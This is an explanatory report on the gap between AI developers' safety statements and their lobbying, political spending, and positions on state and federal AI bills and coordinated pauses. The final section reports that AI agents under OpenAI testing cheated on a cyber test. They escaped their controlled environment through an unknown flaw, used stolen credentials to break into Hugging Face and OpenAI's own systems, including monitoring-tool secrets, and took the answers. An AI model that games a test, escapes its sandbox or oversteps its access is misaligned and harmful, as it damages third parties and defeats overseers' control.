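# Why AI company leaders endorse safety while resisting regulation, coordination and in-house safety teams

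## What exactly is to be explained?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Leaders of several of them have warned for years that the technology could cause a catastrophe. Some of these companies, or people close to them, have also worked against laws addressing that danger. *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* (Rozen, 2026), published by Reuters in October 2026, describes a current case. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had signed a voluntary safety agreement with the US government. At the same time, Leading the Future, a political group that had received $25 million from Brockman and his wife, was spending millions to elect members of Congress who oppose restrictions on AI.

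A campaigner from a rival political group told Reuters that such leaders "pay lip service to regulation" because they can see where public opinion is. Brockman had written in 2025 that supporting AI does not mean opposing regulation. Either could be right, and judging between them requires knowing what the warnings are about and which rules are in dispute.

### What the warnings and the rules are about

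Many of the warnings concern alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines misalignment as an AI's tendency to use its abilities against human intentions or values. It defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it.

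California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, gives "catastrophic risk" a legal definition. Under the law, recorded in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a risk is catastrophic if a developer's model could foreseeably contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also result from expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The gravest warnings about AI concern far greater harm than this threshold requires. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

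The term "frontier model" ordinarily means one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. SB 53 instead defines it as a broad, adaptable model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, did not exceed that threshold. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. The largest models may still exceed the threshold, and SB 53 requires a state department to reassess the definition every year. But when a company says it supports "rules for frontier models", its position is unclear unless it specifies which models it means.

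A binding rule is a legal requirement with a penalty, while a voluntary commitment is a promise that a company may drop. SB 53 falls between the two because it makes companies' commitments binding but lets the companies decide much of their content. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must write and publish its own framework for managing catastrophic risk, and must then comply with it or face civil penalties. The developer can rewrite the framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

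The fight over who should make such rules is largely about federal preemption, the doctrine that federal law overrides conflicting state law. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) distinguishes express preemption, where Congress writes the override into a statute, from implied preemption, where courts infer it. In AI politics, the word usually means a proposed federal law that would stop states from making or enforcing their own AI rules. Such a law could leave the country with tougher rules than before if it included strict federal requirements, but without any requirements it would simply remove the state rules. Someone who calls for "a national framework" could want either outcome.

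### Three kinds of resistance

Lobbying against a bill, or paying to elect its opponents, is resistance to binding rules. In the United States, the money can go through a super PAC, which the Federal Election Commission's *Political Action Committees (PACs)* defines as a committee that may take unlimited contributions from individuals, companies and unions to pay for independent political spending. It may not give directly to candidates or parties. It must report its donors, but the original source of the money does not always become public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*.

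Resistance to agreements among developers to slow down is a different matter, and positions on it were changing quickly at the end of 2026. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt "common limits" on their models and not cross a limit until they reach a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing comparable data and offering to work on shared measures, while listing drawbacks of the measure Pachocki had proposed. Since these are still proposals, a developer that likes the idea but has not yet slowed down has declined to go first rather than refused an agreement.

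Company leaders also resist separate in-house safety teams. Such a team studies the dangers of the company's models and has its own staff, its own leader and some claim on computing power. Managers can dissolve it and spread its work among the product groups without changing the company's public policy. Outsiders may then find it hard to tell whether the work has continued.

An explanation that fits one of these can fail on another. A leader who fears losing ground to a less careful rival has an obvious reason not to slow down alone. But that leader ought to welcome a law that slows every rival equally, so fear of rivals does not by itself explain lobbying against one, unless the rival is in a country that the law does not reach. Fear of rivals also explains the closure of a safety team only if the team was slowing the company down or using up resources. Sincere disagreement about a bill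 might account for a great deal of lobbying, but it does not explain a company's decisions about its own safety team.

### When words and acts conflict

Words and actions conflict when a person or company backs a particular measure and, at about the same time, uses money or influence to stop it. Many of the apparent contradictions in this field don't meet that definition, because the actor, the measure or the period differs.

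A person can consistently support "regulation" and oppose a particular bill, because the word doesn't specify a measure. Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026) describes Altman going to Washington in June 2026 to ask for more government testing of AI models and to argue against requiring developers to get approval before a release. These positions are compatible because a government can test models without having the power to veto their release, though one can think that policy too weak.

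A company that fought California's AI safety bill SB 1047 but accepted its successor, SB 53, may not have changed its view, because the bills differ. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after the 2024 session. A staff analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as much narrower and as relying on transparency with a very light touch.

A preference for federal over state rules is also consistent with endorsing safety, though it matters what the company does next. Anthropic backed SB 53 even though it thought the federal level was the best place for frontier safety, because AI advances "won't wait for consensus in Washington", as quoted in CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. OpenAI took a similar position a year later. Lehane (2026), its head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company wanted mandatory national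 requirements and would support state bills until Congress acted. By contrast, a company that rejects each state bill because a federal law would be better, but does nothing to bring one about, can defend each refusal on its own and never have to accept a rule.

People also change their minds. Lehane said openly that OpenAI was now backing some bills it had not endorsed before because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. By late July 2026, less than two months after the trip to argue against approvals, Altman was telling Congress that he supported legislation to slow AI development. Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) linked the shift to two OpenAI agents that had gone rogue. A reversal like this may be sincere or convenient, but differing statements from June and July do not amount to a contradiction.

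A real conflict would be a company that endorses mandatory audits and pays to defeat them. Brockman's case is close to this but not clearly an example of it. Brockman signed the safety agreement for OpenAI but gave the money privately, and OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) says that no outside political group speaks for the company. The agreement was voluntary, whereas Leading the Future objects to regulations that "unduly constrain or delay" AI development, which could permit some audits and exclude others. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman also told staff there were no plans for another gift of that size. The conflict is real if the candidates whom the group supports would vote down safeguards that Brockman wants in law, which can be checked against voting records and bills.

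### Cheap talk and costly signals

This test is easy to pass, because a company can be perfectly consistent by saying agreeable things and doing nothing. Two terms from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, are therefore useful. Cheap talk is a statement that requires no sacrifice from the speaker, so sincere and insincere speakers can both make it. A costly signal is an act that requires too great a sacrifice for an insincere actor to imitate. Game Theory 101's *Costly Signaling*, a teaching page, explains that those who care less about an issue will not make the sacrifice, so the audience learns something from seeing it made.

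CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used a somewhat wider definition in a 2023 brief on AI. There a statement can itself be a costly signal, as long as the speaker would pay a political, reputational or financial price for going back on it. The brief has four varieties:

- Tying hands: a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test models.
- Sunk costs: spending at the outset, for example on testing facilities.
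- Instalment costs, which fall due later, as with continuing verification of AI systems.
- Reducible costs: an outlay that the company can partly earn back, such as investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

By this standard, OpenAI's endorsement of four California bills in September 2026 was a fairly weak signal. The bills had already passed the legislature, so the endorsement came too late to win over legislators, though it might have encouraged the governor. According to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026), Newsom signed two of them, both on independent assessment and auditing, on the day of the announcement. Supporting the bills while the votes were still in doubt would have been a greater sacrifice and a stronger signal. However, the company has now publicly called for mandatory federal rules, and it will look bad if it fights them.

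Safety statements can also carry legal risk. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

### The same inconsistency can have different effects

Critics often call this hypocrisy, but philosophers disagree about what hypocrisy is. In *Hypocrisy as Two-Faced*, Shea lists four accounts of it (deceit, a lack of seriousness about morality, a mismatch between judgement and action, and disregard for other people's equal standing) and finds serious objections to each. A more neutral term is "the gap", meaning the difference between what developers or their leaders say about safety and what they do in lobbying, spending, coordination or staffing.

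The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2024) focused more on the effects of hypocrisy than on its definition. *Reformative Hypocrisy, and Paying Close Enough Attention to Selectively Reward It* describes a hypothetical laboratory that says nobody should be allowed to build artificial general intelligence (AI that rivals people in every area) without regulation, but builds it anyway. The laboratory is open about this in both of the versions Critch compares. In the reformative version, it keeps calling for regulation and uses its own success to show why regulation is necessary, which helps to create the missing rule. In the erosive version, it declares regulation hopeless and puts no effort into it, which teaches everyone to stop expecting the rule.

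Critch ranked both above dishonest hypocrisy, such as calling for regulation while covertly undermining it. But Critch conceded that the dishonest kind can pass for the reformative kind for a long time. A company's statements alone are not enough to tell the two apart, so one has to watch where it puts its effort over several years.

The reformative laboratory is arguably not a hypocrite. People do not usually call someone a hypocrite for campaigning for higher taxes while paying only what the law requires, and Critch acknowledged that the word may be wrong. But the comparison is imperfect, because one person's taxes barely affect the budget, while a developer that trains a frontier model may add to the danger it warns about.

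Anthropic is an obvious candidate for the reformative label because it trains frontier models while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for coordination on the pace of development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on the company's own work and says it would expect them to shift if such coordination came about. This implies that its present pace depends partly on what others do. Whether the label fits depends on how hard Anthropic works for that coordination and what it would give up to get it. The same criteria apply to OpenAI, which has called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

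### Five explanations

Each of the proposed explanations for the gap fits in a sentence:

- Reputation: leaders make safety statements because these win trust, staff or lighter regulation, whatever the leaders believe.
- Race: leaders want more caution but think that being cautious alone would only hand the lead to a rival.
- Confidence: leaders take the danger seriously but expect to solve the problem in time, so outside restraint looks unnecessary or harmful to them.
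- Policy disagreement: leaders want safety and sincerely think that a particular rule would not deliver it.
- Divided company: statements and actions come from different people with different aims, so no single mind holds both positions.

These explanations can be true together, and some reinforce each other. A leader who is confident of solving alignment has even more reason to want to build powerful AI before a rival who might not try to solve it. One explanation probably doesn't cover everyone, since a single company can employ a chief scientist who is frightened of AI, a lobbyist who sincerely dislikes a bill's wording and a publicist who promotes safety because it attracts customers.

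The gap between what leaders say about safety and what they do also differs by company. When an interviewer asked Mark Zuckerberg of Meta in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical". If a leader with that view opposes a safety law, there is little to explain. Anthropic has given at least $40 million to Public First Action, a political committee that opposes federal preemption, as Rozen reported. Its spending on state rules is therefore consistent with what it says about them. If Anthropic has a gap, it is more likely to be between what it says about safety and its continued training of models. OpenAI is harder to place because what it said about regulation in June 2026 differed from what it said in September.

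## What have AI companies said and done about regulation?

### 2022 and 2023: licences in Washington, exemptions in Brussels

In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the US Senate for a stricter system than any American state has enacted since. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) urged the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold, but didn't say where the threshold should be. Developers would test these models before release, have outsiders test them too, and publish the results. Altman also wanted governments to work out how to license AI internationally.

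PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) reported that Altman used the hearing to ask for a US or global agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could take those licences away. Licensing is stronger than registration because it lets a government refuse permission as well as learn who is building what. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls for AI to be regulated*, which summarises a Washington Post report, lists independent audits among his other requests.

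Five weeks later, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), an article in TIME magazine, used European Commission records to show that OpenAI had tried to narrow the EU's AI Act. The Act puts its strictest requirements, such as traceability and human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. Earlier drafts suggested that general-purpose models were high-risk regardless of how they were used.

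Three OpenAI employees took their concerns about this to Commission officials in June 2022. A Commission source told Perrigo that OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like". In September the company followed up with a seven-page white paper. OpenAI wrote there that GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, was not a high-risk system by itself, although people could put its abilities to high-risk uses. It also asked officials to:

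- drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work;
- exempt some uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions, or exam questions for a person to select from;
- let developers update a system quickly for safety reasons without first going through a long official assessment.

OpenAI got much of what it wanted. The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out both the amendment and the wording about general-purpose systems. Makers of "foundation models" (powerful models trained on large quantities of data) got a shorter list of duties: prevent illegal output, disclose the use of copyrighted training data and assess risks. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI influenced the result.

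OpenAI sent the white paper eight months before Altman's testimony and two months before it launched ChatGPT, so the documents don't show the company requesting strict rules in one capital while fighting them in another. It came closest to doing that in May 2023, when Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He soon withdrew the threat. An OpenAI spokesperson told TIME that the company had supported the separate category for foundation models.

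The two positions could also be consistent, since a licensing threshold set above GPT-3 would not have covered GPT-3. But in the white paper, OpenAI said it was concerned that the Act would capture *all* its general-purpose systems, and it made no exception for more powerful future ones. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now, who reviewed the document for TIME, read it as a request to let the company regulate itself.

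Other developers had taken less of a public stand in favour of regulation. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compiled a table of companies' policy positions up to mid-2025. It lists Google DeepMind as lobbying against the high-risk label, and Meta as lobbying against strict duties for general-purpose models and for an exemption for open-source systems. Meta's lobbying was consistent with the public criticism of its chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, who called the EU's approach too restrictive. The institute found no public information on lobbying over the Act by Anthropic or xAI.

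In 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice that describes how developers of general-purpose models can comply with its AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

### 2024: California's SB 1047

SB 1047 would have required developers of very large models to assess them for catastrophic risk before release, undergo third-party evaluation and report safety incidents. It was the first serious attempt by a US state to impose such duties by law, and AI companies disagreed about it.

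Google registered its position with the legislature as "oppose unless amended". Meta registered only "concerns", although the Future of Life Institute counts its lobbying as opposition. Both companies wanted rules that followed federal policy. OpenAI publicly opposed the bill in August 2024, arguing in part that it could drive advanced research abroad. One requirement OpenAI objected to, third-party evaluation, was close to what Altman had asked the Senate for fifteen months earlier, except that a state would now impose it.

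Anthropic first took the position "support if amended", and legislators softened several key provisions after it raised concerns. Dario Amodei then wrote to Governor Newsom that the new version's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain of this and still found parts of the bill worrying. He cautiously approved of the bill but did not endorse it. Someone who preferred the original bill could fairly complain that Anthropic had helped to weaken it.

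Elon Musk, xAI's chief executive, backed SB 1047 in a post on X, calling it a tough call but saying that California should probably pass it. He also claimed to have advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years. Newsom vetoed the bill, so no company had to comply with it, and the companies' response to it can be judged only by the positions they took.

### 2025: Altman's second hearing, and federal preemption

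Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a hearing about winning the AI race with China. Asked how far ahead the United States was, he replied that it was hard to say but "not a huge amount of time". Goldman (2025) noted in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations* that Altman's testimony lacked the references to AI safety that had appeared dozens of times in 2023. Altman now wanted "sensible regulation" that would not slow American companies down.

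The most quoted word from the hearing was "disastrous", and accounts differ on what Altman applied it to. According to the introduction to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, he was rejecting proposals that developers vet their own systems before release. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) and GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'* both describe the target as prior approval by the government. The second reading is more plausible, because OpenAI already vetted its own systems and Altman would hardly have called that disastrous.

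On that reading, Altman reversed his position on the same measure, since a licence to release a model is a form of prior approval. In 2023 a licensing agency had been his "number one" recommendation, GigaLaw recalled. He was lukewarm even about having the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that cannot veto a model, set standards for AI. "I don't think we need it," he said, before conceding that it could be helpful.

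OpenAI's lobbying in 2025 matched this testimony. While the White House was preparing an AI Action Plan, OpenAI, Google and Meta each told it that they wanted a single national framework to override state AI laws. OpenAI's position had changed since 2023.

Anthropic, by contrast, lobbied that spring against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Congress was considering as part of a large budget bill. In June 2025 Amodei argued in the *New York Times* that states should keep the power to set transparency and safety standards. Governors, state attorneys general and state legislators also objected, and Congress rejected the moratorium. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, a later attempt to attach preemption of state AI laws to defence legislation also failed. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order intended to undercut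 state AI laws.

### 2025: SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Anthropic supported California's SB 53, which makes large developers publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. OpenAI resisted the bill. In an August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom, it asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Meta waited until the legislature had passed the bill, then called it a step in the right direction with room for improvement.

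The version that passed was weaker than the original. The San Francisco Public Press reported that late amendments cut fines, narrowed whistleblower protections, relaxed reporting duties and removed third-party audits. It linked these changes to complaints from industry lobbyists, who had come to the state Capitol in large numbers during the final weeks. It did not link particular amendments to particular companies, so we can't tell from its account who had the audits removed.

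New York's RAISE Act requires developers of large models to set out their safety measures and report serious incidents. Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it. The largest companies mostly responded through trade associations. Tech:NYC, which Meta co-founded and which also represents Google, warned that the bill could conflict with federal policy. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Meta and Google, asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it. The AI Alliance, which Meta also belongs to, wrote to state leaders objecting to the bill's scope. Jack Clark, who leads Anthropic's policy work, criticised the bill too, which suggests that Anthropic does not support every state safety bill.

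A company can benefit from its trade association's letter without having to defend it, so the record on RAISE is harder to interpret than the record on SB 1047, where companies registered positions under their own names.

Gounardes told Transformer that the lobbying over the RAISE Act was the most intense since a fight over social media legislation two years before (*An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*). FeedBagel's *New York's AI Safety Bill Weakened After Tech Companies and Universities Lobby* reports that one group of technology companies and universities spent between $17,000 and $25,000 in a month on ads against the bill.

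Hochul rewrote the bill to resemble SB 53 and signed it in December 2025. In Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure*, Bores attributed the rewrite to industry pressure. He had an interest in saying so, because he was by then running for Congress against industry-funded opposition, but the final law did end up closer to one the big developers could accept.

### 2026: federal review before release

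In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before their release, as Lawfare explained in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement, so it is not a binding rule in the sense used here.

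Events that month made it look less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, a separate legal power, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis called the result a licensing system in practice.

Altman had gone to Washington that same June to argue against mandatory approvals, and he continued to praise voluntary review. At a G20 meeting in September, he called the government's review of Astra, OpenAI's next model, a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated "critical" for cyber capability on its own scale, a level that requires stronger safeguards during development and before release.

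Brockman later signed the voluntary safety agreement. Rozen reported that its six signatories promised to work with "independent auditors" and to keep their AI tools from breaking into computer systems in unintended ways. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) described venture capitalists and founders at San Francisco's Tech Week as very enthusiastic about this voluntary approach.

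Outsiders cannot easily check how the pre-release reviews work or how demanding they are, so they have little basis for judging a company's praise of them. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that in early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

### 2026: the state audit bills

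Illinois's SB 315 requires audits, which California had removed from SB 53. Edinger (2026), in *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, described the bill as requiring an annual independent audit of a frontier developer's safety practices and noted its broad support in the legislature. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, as Carson (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. California, New York and Illinois then all had laws on frontier AI. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups the three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

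Massachusetts could go further. On 24 July its Senate passed a $575.4 million economic development package that included AI regulations, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). The most detailed comparison with Illinois comes from Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*:

- In Illinois an auditor checks once a year whether a developer is following its own safety guidelines and making the disclosures that the law requires.
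- The Massachusetts proposal has a similar annual check. In addition, outside evaluators would assess the danger of the models themselves at least every 120 days, whatever the developer's guidelines say, and the findings would become public. The state could not use them to halt development.

A developer with lax guidelines could pass the Illinois audit just by following them. Under the Massachusetts proposal, an evaluator could still tell the public that the developer's model might contribute to a catastrophe. The proposal sets nearly the same threshold of harm for a catastrophe as SB 53 does.

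Anthropic called the Massachusetts bill "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". Two safety groups, Encode and Secure AI Project, also supported it. OpenAI and Google opposed it, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. In letters to legislators in August, OpenAI's policy executives instead recommended an annual audit like the one in Illinois and warned against "fragmented oversight" by different states. The company also said that frequent reviews would delay models useful for cyber defence.

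Trade associations took a harder line than OpenAI did in its own letters. In July, CCIA and the Software & Information Industry Association (CCIA and SIIA, 2026) opposed a Massachusetts House amendment that would have required an annual compliance audit, citing "significant practical and implementation concerns". They made the same objection in nearly the same words in another letter, about an earlier House bill (CCIA and SIIA, 2026). Illinois had just enacted roughly the same requirement, and OpenAI was about to recommend it. Google belongs to CCIA, so one of its trade associations was opposing even the milder kind of audit.

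Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Bores replied on X in September that technology companies have a long history of "messaging one thing" and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that Bores was referring to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory third-party audits in states including Massachusetts. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that the big problem was the lack of a formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents, and that OpenAI was working on one.

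Ball's answer addressed incident reports but not the charge about audits. Judging by OpenAI's letters, "weaken" is accurate for Massachusetts, where the company asked legislators to replace evaluations every four months with one audit a year. "Defeat" is too strong if it means that OpenAI wanted no mandatory audits there, because the company recommended the Illinois audits, which are mandatory and done by third parties. The letters don't show whether OpenAI opposed audits more strongly in private or in other states.

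Later in September, OpenAI endorsed California's audit bills and called for mandatory national rules, its clearest change of position in the three years since Altman's first hearing. The Massachusetts proposal remained unresolved. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) explains that the House version of the package, which passed by 148 votes to 2, has no provisions on frontier AI. A committee from both chambers had been negotiating since 30 July and had not reached agreement by 3 December. If the chambers do not agree by 5 January 2027, the bill dies with the session.

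Preemption also remained in dispute. Amodei called federal preemption of state rules "too blunt". Yet Anthropic had been circulating in Congress a draft federal bill that would have overridden some state laws. Politico published the draft in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reported that Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording because it was "not precise enough". By then, OpenAI had moved towards Anthropic's position and was backing some state bills.

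### The money

Companies must disclose what they spend on lobbying the US federal government. The disclosures list subjects but do not say which side of an issue a company took, so the totals measure effort and nothing else. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) gives these figures for the second quarter of 2026:

| Company | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 |
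|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million |
| Google | $3.57 million |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million |
| Anthropic | nearly $2 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

OpenAI's figure was its highest for any quarter. Anthropic spent $3.1 million in 2025 and more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026, putting it on course to more than double its spending. It listed AI safety standards, export controls and cybersecurity among its lobbying subjects, while OpenAI listed copyright, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity and privacy. The totals for Meta, Google and Microsoft cover many issues besides AI safety, such as Meta's lobbying on children's online safety and energy infrastructure.

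The wider industry spends far more. *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026) reported that eleven large technology companies spent more than $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025. It also cited a count by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, of 3,570 people who lobbied on AI that year, 26% of all federal lobbyists. The count includes people who worked on self-driving vehicles and data centres, so it overstates how many worked on frontier AI.

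Election money is easier to interpret because political groups support or oppose particular candidates. Leading the Future said in February 2026 that it had $125 million. Besides the Brockmans' $25 million, it received $50 million from Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, which is an investor in OpenAI. Rozen took the $50 million figure from Federal Election Commission records.

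By October the group was spending in at least 48 House and Senate races. The candidates it supported included Andy Barr, a Senate candidate in Kentucky who favours a federal law to block state AI rules, and two other Republicans, Julia Letlow and Amanda McKinney, who say they oppose "heavy-handed" regulation of AI. Build American AI, a nonprofit affiliated with the group, used social media advertisements to ask Congress for a national standard in place of state rules.

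Anthropic had given Public First Action at least $40 million by October, more than the Brockmans gave to Leading the Future. In February, Moore had put the planned spending of the group Anthropic backs at only $20 million. Meta had $65 million to spend through its own super PACs.

The 2026 Democratic primary for Jerry Nadler's House seat in New York, in which Bores was a candidate, drew the most attention. Leading the Future campaigned against Bores, whom Fox News quoted complaining of being the target of a $100 million campaign. That was roughly the group's whole fund at the time. By late February 2026 its affiliates had spent $5.1 million on all federal races combined, so they must have spent less than that against Bores. Most of the group's advertisements across all races did not mention AI. Moore compared this to the cryptocurrency industry's campaign in the previous election, which helped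 to remove legislators who wanted stronger consumer protection.

### Positions by company and measure

A dash means the sources named above record no position on that measure. The preemption row covers only 2025 because OpenAI's position changed in 2026.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act drafts, 2022–23 | Lobbied to narrow | – | Lobbied to narrow | Lobbied to narrow | – |
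| EU code of practice, 2025 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed safety chapter only |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Opposed | Sought changes, then cautious approval | Opposed unless amended | Lobbied against | Musk supported |
| Federal preemption, 2025 | Supported | Opposed | Supported | Supported | – |
| SB 53, 2025 | Resisted | Supported | – | Mild approval after passage | – |
| RAISE Act, 2025 | – | Policy chief critical | Trade groups opposed | Trade groups opposed | – |
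| Massachusetts evaluations, 2026 | Opposed, preferring annual audits | Supported | Opposed | – | – |

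## What have they said and done about slowing down together?

### 2023: a warning that asked for nothing

In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the best-known warning about AI, but none had signed a letter two months earlier that asked AI laboratories to stop.

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. Kahn (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed it, including Elon Musk and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. No leading developer paused, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

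The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, issued the warning in May. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* reproduces its single sentence, which states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent researchers.

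The sentence names no measure and nobody who should take one, so a signatory could start training a larger model the next day, or lobby against a safety law, without breaking a promise. Signing is evidence of what these leaders were willing to say they believed, but not of what they would give up. It did carry a small risk, because critics could later quote a chief executive who had compared the company's own field to nuclear war.

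### June 2026: Anthropic's conditional offer

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic's reason was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor. Its *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase in May. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic thought this figure overstated the gain in productivity.

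Anthropic said it expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. That would require several well-funded laboratories, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. They would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic pointed out that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and that a developer who cheated could take the lead. It did not offer to pause alone. It conceded that it could do so immediately, but said this would mostly change which company was in front.

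Anthropic gives up nothing by making the offer until somebody builds tools to verify a slowdown, and "expect" is weaker than "promise". Still, the offer went further than the 2023 statement because, if the tools existed and Anthropic's rivals slowed down, outsiders could see whether Anthropic did too. Anthropic said its research arm, the Anthropic Institute, would help create those tools. Until they exist, the best test of the offer is how much effort the company puts into that work.

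Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* noted that the call came days after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, accused the big AI companies of "jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train". The timing is weak evidence that the call was hype, because investors who might like to hear that a company's product is powerful enough to need a pause would still not want one.

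### July 2026: the Hugging Face breach

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had given them a cybersecurity test in what DW described as a closely controlled environment with limited internet access.

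*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents cheated by using a previously unknown software flaw to reach the open internet, then using stolen credentials and other exploits to enter Hugging Face's systems and take the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself. It had already told law enforcement by the time OpenAI connected the activity to its own testing, days later.

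Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for one of its security monitoring tools. Another outside company, Modal Labs, was also a victim. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during tests before release.

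Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. Axios later reported that the pause covered parts of OpenAI's frontier development. The company also deactivated and encrypted the prototype.

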